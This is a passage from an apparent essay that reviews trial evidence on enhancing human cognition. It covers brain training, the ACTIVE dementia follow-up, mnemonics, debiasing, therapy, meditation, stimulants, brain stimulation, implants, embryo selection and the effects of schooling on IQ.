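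Score gains from retaking a test can also look like transfer. In a six-week trial with adults aged 18 to 40, reported in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, scores on several intelligence tests rose after training, but they rose by about as much among people who had no contact with the researchers between tests.

### How better comparisons shrink the effect

*Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Daniel Simons and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the papers that supporters of brain training had cited as evidence. It found plenty of evidence that people improve at the tasks they practice, less that they improve at similar tasks, and little that they think better in everyday life. Many of the trials were also too small. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined studies in which the typical group had about 20 people. A trial of that size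 can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, or more than 12 IQ points. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group.

Small trials cause a further problem if researchers publish only the exciting results. Suppose a program does nothing. Large trials will find effects near zero, but results from small trials will vary widely, and if only the high ones are published, the published small trials will show a benefit. Sala and colleagues corrected for this mainly by plotting each trial's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and extending the line to a standard error of zero. If trials with a standard error of 0.3 averaged a g of 0.3 and those with a standard error of 0.1 averaged 0.1, the line would reach an effect of zero at that point, and the apparent benefit would be an artifact.

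Their study was a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of other meta-analyses. For working-memory training, the average effects immediately after training were:

| Trials included | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All control groups | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Active only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 |

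Near transfer, meaning better scores on other memory tests, remained after both corrections. It was largest in children without learning disabilities, at about 0.5 before a statistical adjustment toward the overall average, and only about 0.15 in adults. Far transfer, to reasoning, language or processing speed, fell from just under two IQ points to a small fraction of one. The average effect of music lessons also fell, from 0.19 across all trials to 0.03 against active controls. The small effect of action video games disappeared only after the correction for publication bias.

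When the main test found no sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero, which biases the result toward their conclusion. This hardly affects the case against far transfer from working-memory training, because the average against active controls was only 0.03 before correction. When they pooled those 70 samples directly, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.07, so the average benefit is unlikely to be much more than one IQ point.

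The later evidence mostly agrees, though the results depend on what researchers count as far transfer. *Training Willpower* covers 16 meta-analyses of training for abilities such as working memory and self-control, and reports that ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. Its far-transfer category includes untrained mental abilities close to the practiced ones, and ratings by people who may have known who had trained. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* describes a three-month trial of a commercial app with 103 healthy older adults, who improved only at the app's own tasks. Among older people with mild cognitive impairment, even near transfer is uncertain. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled six trials with 376 participants and found an effect of 0.14, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.50.

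### A school trial with a different result

The main contrary evidence comes from Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*. They randomly assigned children aged six and seven to working-memory training during normal school hours or to ordinary teaching. The trained children improved in working memory, and also in geometry, fluid intelligence and impulse control. The gains beyond working memory became fully visible only after 12 to 13 months, according to the 2020 working paper on the trial. Three to four years after the training, trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

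The delay matters because Sala and colleagues measured effects only at the end of training. Too few trials had followed people for longer. If a child with a slightly better working memory gets more out of each lesson, the benefit should start small and accumulate. Such an improvement in learning would be closer to the self-improvement Yudkowsky had in mind than a higher score on a memory test.

Another school trial found much less. Rode, Robson and colleagues (*Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, 2014) gave 156 third-grade children an average of 17 half-hour training sessions and compared them with 126 who had normal classes. The trained children made strong gains on the training task but only very small, inconsistent gains in working memory and school achievement. They were older than Berger's children, and testing them a year later might have given a different result. Neither trial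 gave its control group a comparable program, so Berger's trial should be repeated with a control group that gets equally novel lessons in something else.

### Speed training and dementia

The ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), which has the longest follow-up of any such trial, recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. It randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group that had no contact with the trainers. Training took up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. The memory and reasoning groups learned explicit strategies, while the speed group only practiced spotting objects on a screen as the display times got shorter and the scenes more crowded.

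Immediately after training, 87 percent of the speed group, 74 percent of the reasoning group and 26 percent of the memory group had reliably improved at the skill they practiced. Speed and reasoning gains from about 12 hours of training were still detectable ten years later, when trained participants also reported less difficulty with everyday tasks such as managing money. The test gains, however, were confined to the trained skills. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), a group that includes members of the ACTIVE team, acknowledge in the conference summary *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* that such training usually fails to transfer.

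In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) then linked 2,021 of the participants to their Medicare records, which show who was diagnosed with dementia. The hazard ratio compares a training group's rate of diagnosis with the control group's, so a ratio of 0.75 means a rate 25 percent lower. Some of the people who completed at least eight of the first ten sessions had been randomly chosen for booster sessions about one and three years after joining.

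| Group | Diagnosed within 20 years | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 48.7% | |
| Memory training | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning training | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed training | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed training without boosters | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

The result for speed training with boosters deserves attention because the diagnoses came from doctors not involved in the trial, and the records covered people who had dropped out. An earlier ten-year follow-up, which used the trial's own tests, also found less dementia after speed training (hazard ratio 0.71), although the confidence interval (0.50 to 0.998) only just excluded no effect.

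There are several reasons to doubt this result. None of the three training groups as a whole differed significantly from the controls. The significant result is one of six comparisons between a type of training, with or without boosters, and the control group. Its interval implies a p value of about 0.02, and a strict correction for six comparisons would require one below 0.01. The preregistered plan did not mention the booster analysis. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial from the beginning. The cleanest comparison is between people in the speed group who were randomly selected for boosters and those who weren't. There the ratio was 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00. It would also be odd if ten sessions made no difference to dementia and up to eight more cut it by a fifth, though boosters may have worked by continuing the training at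 a harder level.

The three full groups had nearly the same ratio. If those ratios reflect a real benefit, it may have little to do with speed training. It could come from meeting in small groups, which the control group did not do. An active control group would have helped test this too.

Baptiste Leurent, a statistician quoted in the newspaper Dawn, said that a single significant subgroup is not usually strong enough evidence that a treatment works. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, Susan Kohlhaas of Alzheimer's Research UK welcomed the study but said it did not show that brain training prevents dementia. A later diagnosis can mean that the disease progressed more slowly, that a person coped better with the same disease, or that her family took longer to notice and send her to a doctor. Any of these could be worth a great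 deal to her without meaning that she thought better than she did at 65.

### Memory techniques

Training a specific method can produce far larger gains. In *Acquisition of a memory skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student, S.F., who could at first repeat about seven random digits. He practiced for about an hour a day, several days a week, for a year and a half. After more than 230 hours, he could repeat 79 digits.

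S.F., a keen runner, remembered groups of digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged these groups into larger groups so that he could retrieve each one. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six. He had found a new algorithm, in Marr's sense, for remembering digits, but his short-term memory had not grown.

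S.F. was one person with an unusually suitable hobby, but trials have shown that ordinary volunteers can learn similar techniques. *Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory* (Martin Dresler and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 51 people with no experience of memory techniques. One group spent six weeks learning the method of loci, which involves picturing each item at a point along a familiar route. An active control group practiced an n-back task, and a third group received no training. Before training, participants recalled fewer than half of 72 words. Afterward, the loci group recalled about 35 more words than before, compared with 11 more for the n-back group and 7 more for the untrained group. Much of the advantage remained four months later. The loci group's brain connections also became more like those of champion memorizers.

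The gain is large, lasts, and holds up against an active control group, but it appears on the kind of task the method suits. *Educating the Brain to Avoid Dementia*, a 2005 review of programs for older adults, found that gains from such strategies were often modest and did not extend beyond the trained skill.

### Training people out of biases

A habit of judgment should be useful in more situations than a technique for memorizing words. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested two ways of teaching such habits in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). Volunteers either watched an instructional video or played a computer game in which they made judgments, received feedback on their own biases and practiced avoiding them. The biases included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game reduced bias by about 32 percent immediately and 24 percent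 at least two months later. The video reduced it by about 19 percent both times.

These results are impressive for a single session, but the later tests resembled the training problems, and volunteers knew the researchers were interested in bias. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to remove that cue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave 290 graduate business students the game and a case to solve, about whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students it was connected to the training. Students who played the game first were 19 percent less likely than those who played it after the case to choose the inferior answer, which fitted their initial hypothesis.

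This is better evidence of transfer than most brain-training trials have produced, but the course timetable, rather than a random draw, determined who trained first. The outcome was also a single decision in a classroom, on a problem that strongly rewards looking for missing evidence. In their 2021 review, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Hans Korteling and colleagues found only about a dozen suitable studies, almost none of which tested transfer to a different setting. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that such training improves decisions in real life. Researchers could fill this gap by following trained people for years and checking decisions they make for their own reasons, such as whom to hire.

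### Therapy and meditation

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is by far the most tested way of deliberately changing how one thinks. A depressed patient learns to notice thoughts such as "I always fail", look for evidence against them, and try activities she has been avoiding. In a 2023 meta-analysis in *World Psychiatry*, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues combined 409 trials of CBT for depression, with 52,702 patients. CBT reduced depression more than control conditions such as a waiting list or usual care, with an effect size of 0.79, and patients were still better off 6 to 12 months later. At that point they were also doing better than patients who had taken medication, with an effect size of 0.34, though few trials followed people for that long.

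So people can learn to manage their own thoughts in a way that outlasts the lessons and improves their lives, but it is less clear that a change in thinking habits is what helps. The advantage of CBT over other psychotherapies, many of which do not train patients to question their thoughts, was only 0.06. In a 1996 trial by Neil Jacobson and colleagues with about 150 patients, those who received only the part of the treatment aimed at becoming more active recovered about as well as those who received the full therapy. The small difference between CBT and other therapies means that the 0.79 can't be read as the effect of learning to reason better. It doesn't make CBT a placebo, because the other therapies also work. The patients were also recovering from an illness that impairs thinking, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about raising healthy minds above where they started.

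Meditation programs train attention more directly, and claims about them have often relied on brain scans. A 2011 study by Britta Hölzel and colleagues reported more gray matter in the hippocampus and other regions after an eight-week mindfulness course, based on 16 people who took the course and 17 who didn't. In *Absence of structural brain changes from mindfulness-based stress reduction* (2022), Tammi Kral and colleagues tested this more rigorously by combining two randomized trials of the same kind of course, with 218 participants. They compared the course with a waiting list and with an active program of exercise, music and nutrition, and found no difference between the groups in gray matter volume, density or thickness.

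Longer training did not change the result much. In the Age-Well trial, which Gaël Chételat and colleagues reported in 2022, 137 older adults spent 18 months learning to meditate, learning English or doing neither. Meditation had no significant effect on the volume of the two brain regions the researchers had chosen in advance. These scans remove one popular reason for thinking that meditation rebuilds the brain in eight weeks, but they can miss changes in the connections between neurons, so they do not show that meditation has no effect on the brain.

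### What a few hours of practice can reveal

In these trials, the more precisely a program specifies what to do and when, the more people gain from it. S.F. had a procedure for remembering digits and multiplied his span by eleven. The business students had a rule about looking for contrary evidence and did somewhat better on a problem where the rule applied. Dual n-back gives people no procedure they could use on other tasks, and its effect on those tasks is close to zero. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ widely, and speed training in ACTIVE may be an exception, since it taught no strategy. But the pattern fits Stanovich's account, in which people can learn a new rule quickly but no instruction enlarges working memory. In the terms used earlier, the successful programs replaced a search method for one class of problems and did not change the brain's own learning rules.

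That conclusion applies to small doses of training. Owen's volunteers could meet the minimum in three hours, Jaeggi's longest program took about eight, and ACTIVE with every booster took no more than about 23. A child may spend that long at school in a week, though the effects of schooling are a separate body of evidence. No trial has randomly assigned people to several years of demanding mental training and compared them with others who worked equally hard at something else. S.F. trained for 230 hours, but on one task, so his results don't show what the same effort would do if a program kept changing the task so that he couldn't rely on a trick.

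The people in these trials also chose to take part. Volunteers may be keener than average, so the trials could overstate how much other people would benefit, or they may already be near their best, so the trials could understate it. Average results could also hide a minority who gain a lot, though Sala and colleagues found almost no real variation between trials in far transfer when they counted only comparisons with active control groups. A long trial would be expensive and many people might drop out, but Age-Well suggests it is feasible, since nearly all of its participants stayed for the full 18 months.

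## Trials of drugs, brain stimulation, implants and genetic selection

Practice changes the brain only indirectly, through what a person repeats. Drugs, electric currents and implanted electrodes act on the neurons themselves, and choosing among embryos affects how a brain grows in the first place. These methods therefore look like the place to test whether people can reshape the brain, which Yudkowsky said they had left alone. But many of the most impressive results restore lost function, as a drug does when it makes a sleepy driver alert again. Enhancement would mean helping a rested, healthy person think better than she ever could before.

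### Stimulants in healthy adults

People who want a "smart drug" mostly turn to three prescription medicines. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

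| Drug | All tests | Significant effects on particular abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall 0.43, sustained attention 0.42, inhibitory control 0.27 |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating of working memory 0.28 |
| Dextroamphetamine | None found | None found |

Most of the testing took place within two and a half hours of a single dose, so the figures don't measure the effects of months of use. The researchers left out more than 20 otherwise eligible studies because they couldn't get the data.

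A better score on a recall test may not mean better work. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students 35 minutes to study four short texts and examined them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average scores, out of 72, were 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 25 students per group, the trial was too small to establish that the drug doesn't help, as the title claims. The students who took it before the exam scored 3.1 points higher than the placebo group, give or take nearly five, which is compatible with no benefit or with one as large as any that Roberts and colleagues found.

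Brain scans suggest that stimulants act more on wakefulness and motivation than on attention itself. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared 337 children who had taken a stimulant on the morning of their scan with more than 5,000 who had not. The groups differed mainly in brain networks involved in arousal and reward, much as children who slept longer differed from those who slept less. Five healthy adults showed the same main changes after taking methylphenidate. Among children with ADHD, those who had taken a stimulant did better on tests and at school. Children who slept too little also had better grades if they took one. Well-rested children without ADHD who took one reacted faster but did no better otherwise. This pattern suggests that stimulants compensate for ADHD or lack of sleep more than they enhance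 cognition in other children. However, the children were not randomly assigned to take stimulants, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

### More effort on a hard problem

Most laboratory tests are simple, and a drug might matter more when a problem requires planning. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, in which a person has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. For example, if the limit is 10 kilograms and the items are one of 6 kilograms worth $66 and two of 5 kilograms worth $50 each, the best choice is the two lighter items, worth $100 together. The obvious method, starting with the item that has the highest value per kilogram, yields only $66 because nothing else fits after the 6-kilogram item.

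Forty adults solved knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. In four sessions at least a week apart, they took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo in random order. They found the best answer to about half the problems, and the drugs did not significantly change this, but the average value of the items they packed fell slightly on the drugs. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine also increased effort, adding about 29 and 19 seconds per problem respectively, along with six or seven extra moves of items in or out of the knapsack. The increases with modafinil were smaller and not significant.

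Each move added less value under all three drugs. The drop was as large as that from making the problems 1.5 steps harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People's first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were moving items more haphazardly.

People whose moves were most productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those below average on the placebo tended to rise above it. Chance alone could explain why good performers moved closer to the average in another session, but not why they tended to fall below it. If the result holds in a sample larger than these 40 people, a stimulant probably won't help anyone who already works methodically.

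Extra effort can improve results. In 2017 Andreas Franke and colleagues gave chess players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo before rapid games against a computer. The players thought for longer on the drugs and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded those losses, players scored higher on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2018 review that draws lessons from chess, concludes that smart drugs have no general effect, since each drug and dose does something different. In all these trials the drugs adjusted how people thought for a few hours, and the change suited some tasks and people better than others.

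### Electric currents through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the head and is meant to make the neurons beneath more or less excitable. A sham version, in which the device soon switches off, is a good placebo. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomized trials in healthy adults, each of which gave both groups the same mental training. Real stimulation improved working memory by 0.19 standard deviations more than sham (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.32). The benefit was significant on the tasks people had practiced. It was smaller and not significant on other working-memory tasks, but the two results were too close to show that the benefit is limited to practiced tasks. The review did not search for unpublished trials,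 so it may overstate the effect.

Results from single trials are mixed. In *Prefrontal TDCS does not improve working memory performance* (2026), one 20-minute session made no difference to working memory in 46 people, including heavy drinkers, smokers and healthy volunteers. *Multisession transcranial direct current stimulation and memory-associated cognitive functions* (2025) reports that repeated sessions improved several abilities in healthy young adults, but not the ability to repeat digits backward, which should improve with a larger working memory. There is also no good evidence that stimulation treats working memory problems. *The efficacy and safety of transcranial direct current stimulation* (2026) reports an average effect on working memory of 0.13 across 12 studies of people with ADHD, which was not significant.

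A trial of a different technique comes closer to testing whether a brain can be made to learn faster. Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, had 72 healthy young adults learn new kinds of arithmetic for half an hour a day over five days. They learned some problems by applying a calculation procedure and others by memorizing the answers. As they practiced, they received randomly fluctuating current over the front of the brain, the same current farther back, or a sham. Frontal stimulation made people about half a second faster on the calculation problems, which the sham group initially took around three seconds to solve. The researchers had predicted a gain in speed based on an earlier trial with the same task, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

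The people who benefited had weaker connections between their frontal and parietal regions beforehand, a pattern that normally went with slower learning. It is unclear how much of the half-second gain came from better learning, because the current was on while people worked and may just have helped them answer faster. Testing the same people on new material weeks later, with the current off, would help distinguish better learning from faster answering.

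### Neurofeedback

Neurofeedback gives people at least a little influence over their neurons, although Hofstadter thought that nobody could think her neurons into working differently. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical rhythms, and a person tries to strengthen one of them, with a display that rewards her when she succeeds.

Manuel Schabus and colleagues had found encouraging signs that strengthening a brain rhythm of 12 to 15 cycles per second improved sleep. In 2017 they ran a stricter test in people with insomnia, who received both real and placebo neurofeedback without knowing which was which. According to a later review, *Neurofeedback and the Neural Representation of Self*, the patients learned to control the rhythm and reported sleeping better. But recordings of their sleep showed no improvement, their memory was no better, and they also showed a learning effect with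 the placebo feedback. *Neurofeedback to enhance sleep quality and insomnia* (2024) pooled five trials and found that people rated their sleep as improving more in the control conditions than with neurofeedback.

Most of these trials tested whether an intervention could restore impaired function, so they can't rule out a benefit for healthy people. But patients with insomnia have more room to improve than people who sleep well, and neurofeedback has not clearly outperformed a placebo even in those patients.

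### Implants

Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have made the best-known attempt at a memory implant. They work with epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. In the memory test, the patient sees a picture, waits, and then has to pick it out from several others. As *Delaying memory decline* (2020) describes, the researchers model how activity in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, drives activity in another, CA1. They then use the model to stimulate CA1 in a matching pattern while the patient looks at a new picture.

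In 2018 Hampson and colleagues reported that this improved patients' memory by about 35 percent. Epilepsy often damages memory, so some of the gain may have been recovery of what the patients had lost. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues tried fixed stimulation patterns meant to help patients remember particular kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings. These clearly changed memory in only about a fifth of cases, sometimes for the worse. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, calls memory implants "largely exploratory", partly because nobody fully understands how human memory works. No trial has tested one in a healthy person, and the risks of brain surgery make such a trial hard to justify.

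Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands, are further along. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of the disease ALS. Electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech let a computer work out the words he was trying to say with 97.5 percent accuracy. He used it to talk with people at about 32 words a minute. This was an enormous improvement for him, but people ordinarily talk at around 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would gain nothing from the device. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, said in September 2025 that 12 people with severe paralysis had received its implants, but that number doesn't show whether the implants helped them.

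### Choosing the best of several embryos

A couple using in vitro fertilization (IVF) may have several embryos and can transfer only one or two. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small estimated effects of thousands of gene variants to give a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. If the couple picks the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over picking one at random is

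gain = i × σ × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and R² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains. The factor i is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws it is about 1.54. R² is divided by 2 because a couple's embryos are siblings, and only about half the variation in scores is between siblings.

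With ten embryos and a score that explains 5 percent of the variance, the gain is

1.54 × 15 × √0.025 ≈ 3.6 IQ points

Choosing among twenty embryos would raise the gain only to 4.4 points, and choosing among five would still give 2.8. A better score would help more than extra embryos, doubling the gain if it explained 20 percent of the variance.

All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby and that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers. The second assumption is doubtful because parents provide a home as well as genes, so a score may partly predict who grew up with more books. If the score explained only 2.5 percent of the variance once we removed this effect, choosing among ten embryos would give 2.6 points. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that scores also predict best in people whose ancestry resembles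 that of the original study participants.

Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimeters of height. They also found that in large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest, so an average gain guarantees little to any one couple.

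In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect, an American company, had told prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from embryo selection. To get six points by choosing among ten embryos, a genetic score would have to explain about 13.5 percent of the variance in IQ and predict differences between siblings as well as it does between unrelated people. The company's claim needs independent testing in families whose data weren't used to build the score, and it will be years before anyone can check it against children born from selected embryos.

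Selection against disease may have larger effects. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, calculated that rejecting only the embryos at very high risk achieves little, while choosing the one with the lowest risk can cut the chance of a disease substantially. But Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, a commentary on the same calculations, saw few benefits. Distinguishing relative from absolute risk makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Halving a 1 percent risk is a large relative reduction, but it spares only one child in 200. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that professional societies consider the method not ready for fertility clinics.

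### Why editing is harder than choosing

Selection can only choose among the genetic combinations that two parents produce. Editing could in principle go further, but it has few useful targets for traits such as intelligence. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues, using data from three million people, found nearly 4,000 variants associated with how long people stay in school. A typical variant was associated with only one or two extra weeks. Adding a year would therefore take dozens of successful edits in one embryo, even if every estimate were right. Many would be wrong, because neighboring variants tend to be inherited together. A variant can predict schooling merely because it sits near another that affects it, and editing the wrong one would do nothing. Each edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere.

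Editing even one gene has proved difficult. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. His edits did not reproduce the natural variant that gives resistance. A court later sent him to prison.

Some single genetic changes noticeably affect thinking, but the well-understood ones are mostly harmful. *Non-invasive prenatal testing for 'non-medical' traits* gives the example of a small deletion on chromosome 15 that lowers IQ by 4.3 points on average. Avoiding that loss is closer to preventing illness than to enhancing a healthy mind.

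### Who changes whom

An adult who takes methylphenidate alters her own brain, but only until the drug wears off, and she relies on chemists to make it. When parents select or edit embryos, at most a family or the species reshapes itself. Parents who edited an embryo would alter their child, but strictly speaking, parents who select one don't, because a different choice would have produced a different child.

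Selection would also be a very slow form of self-improvement. Even if a selected child grew up to design better polygenic scores, each round would take 25 years or more. If one birth in fifty involved selection in the first round, and each selected child gained 3.6 IQ points, that generation's average IQ would rise by only about 0.07 points.

The ethics also depend on whether people are changing themselves or choosing for someone else. Critics of smart drugs worry that if some students take them, others will feel they have to, despite the risks, which for methylphenidate include heart problems, abuse and, rarely, psychosis. One reply is that adults already drink coffee to work longer and are entitled to take risks with their own bodies. That reply is weaker when the pressure comes from an employer or a competitive exam. The trial results are a more practical reply, because much of the pressure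 comes from people believing the drugs work better than they do.

A future child can't consent, which many people see as a reason to leave the choice of embryo to chance. Defenders of selection answer that the child can't consent to a random choice either, and that parents make many lasting decisions for their children. They can add that the selected child has no complaint, since she would not otherwise exist. But this argument doesn't apply to editing, and it doesn't answer objections about the effects on other people. IVF is expensive, so wealthy families would benefit first, and genetic scores that work best for people of European ancestry would widen the gap. People may also distinguish between preventing illness and improving traits. In a 2024 American survey, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, 77 percent approved of screening for schizophrenia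 and 81 percent for cancer, while support for selecting traits was much lower.

### Why evolution had not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosophers Bostrom and Sandberg proposed a test for enhancements, which they updated with van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). The test is to ask why, if a change would be beneficial, we have not already evolved that way. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

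They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that an old trade-off no longer makes sense. Evolution may have been unable to produce the change, or too slow. Or the change may serve something people value that doesn't help them reproduce, as contraception does.

The evolutionary case for stimulants is mixed. Our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision more than they needed to concentrate on a single task, so a drug that narrows attention might suit modern work. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about using drugs to sleep less, because sleep has several functions that nobody fully understands. The knapsack results suggest another drawback, since people on the drugs persisted more but searched less well.

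No animal could grow a silicon chip, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that this explains why evolution did not produce an implant's benefits only if evolution had no other way to produce them. Natural selection could presumably have made the hippocampus store more with ordinary neurons, so anyone proposing a memory implant for healthy people still has to explain why it did not. The reason might be that forgetting is useful or that stronger memories use too much energy.

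The best explanation for why evolution hasn't already made the changes that embryo selection could make is that evolution is slow and weak. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. Most variants in a polygenic score probably affect fitness far less, and some may fall below the drift barrier, where chance outweighs selection. A couple could therefore pick a combination that evolution had no practical way to assemble. But a variant can affect several traits. The ε4 version of the gene APOE raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhea in childhood, so selecting against it may make sense only where the water is clean. Nobody knows what else most of the thousands of variants in a score do.

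A proposed change can pass the test before anyone knows how to carry it out. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and before cesarean sections, a baby with a larger head was more likely to get stuck at birth. With plentiful food and modern obstetrics, the benefits of slightly more brain growth in the womb might now outweigh these drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues give this proposal a green light, but nobody has found a safe way to do it.

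## Evidence from schooling, literacy and thinking tools

Schooling is a much older way to change how children's minds develop. Between 1955 and 1972, for example, the Norwegian government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. No laboratory trial can match a change of that size. Researchers also can't pick children at random to leave school early, so they look for natural experiments, in which a law or an accident of timing gives similar people different amounts of schooling.

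### How much a year of school adds

People who spend longer in education do better on intelligence tests, but children who already do well tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that tried to separate the effect of education from this tendency.

Some of the studies used reforms such as the Norwegian law, which took effect at different times in different areas, with essentially random timing. Brinch and Galloway compared young men from different areas, using a test that the army gave to conscripts at about 19. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of school, while the average across all the reform studies was 2.1 points. For example, suppose a reform raises average IQ in an area by one point but average schooling by only half a year,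 because many children would have stayed on anyway. The estimated gain is then two points per year of school. Such an estimate applies only to children whom the law kept in school, and it assumes that the reform affected scores in no other way.

Other studies used birthday cutoffs for starting school. If a district admits children who turn six by August 31, a child with a birthday on that day starts school a year before one who is a day younger. Researchers estimate how much scores rise with each month of age within a grade, then measure the extra jump between grades. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did. The average gain in studies of this kind was 5.2 points, but it was larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8). The children were also only about ten when tested, and Ritchie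 and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

The remaining studies compared adults who had the same test score in childhood but different amounts of later education. They scored 1.2 points higher for each extra year. Errors in the childhood test can produce a gain like this even if education has no effect. Suppose two eleven-year-olds score 110, but one of them had a bad day and would usually score 115. She is more likely to go to university, and when she scores 115 at forty, university seems to have added five points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) argues that the estimated benefit of higher education shrinks once researchers account for these errors.

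Correcting for possible publication bias lowered the averages to 1.4 points for the reform studies, 4.2 for the birthday studies and 1.1 for the others. In the reform studies, people in their seventies had gained about as much as 18-year-olds. This is much stronger evidence of a lasting benefit than brain-training trials have produced. But nobody has shown that each further year adds as much as the last, so we can't multiply these figures by twelve to get the effect of a whole education.

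### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the component that the tests share *g*, for general ability. School might raise *g*, which would raise every score, or it might teach separate skills that each raise a few scores. Either would raise IQ, because an IQ score combines results from many tasks.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to tell these apart using 1,091 people from Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, in 1947, and they took ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared statistical models that allowed for the score at 11. In the best model, schooling directly raised seven of the ten scores and had no link to *g*. The other three tests involved repeating digits backward, reordering letters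 and numbers, and remembering sequences of locations, all of which rely on working memory. The same group had previously found no association between education and reaction time. These results are what we would expect if school teaches knowledge and methods but doesn't enlarge working memory.

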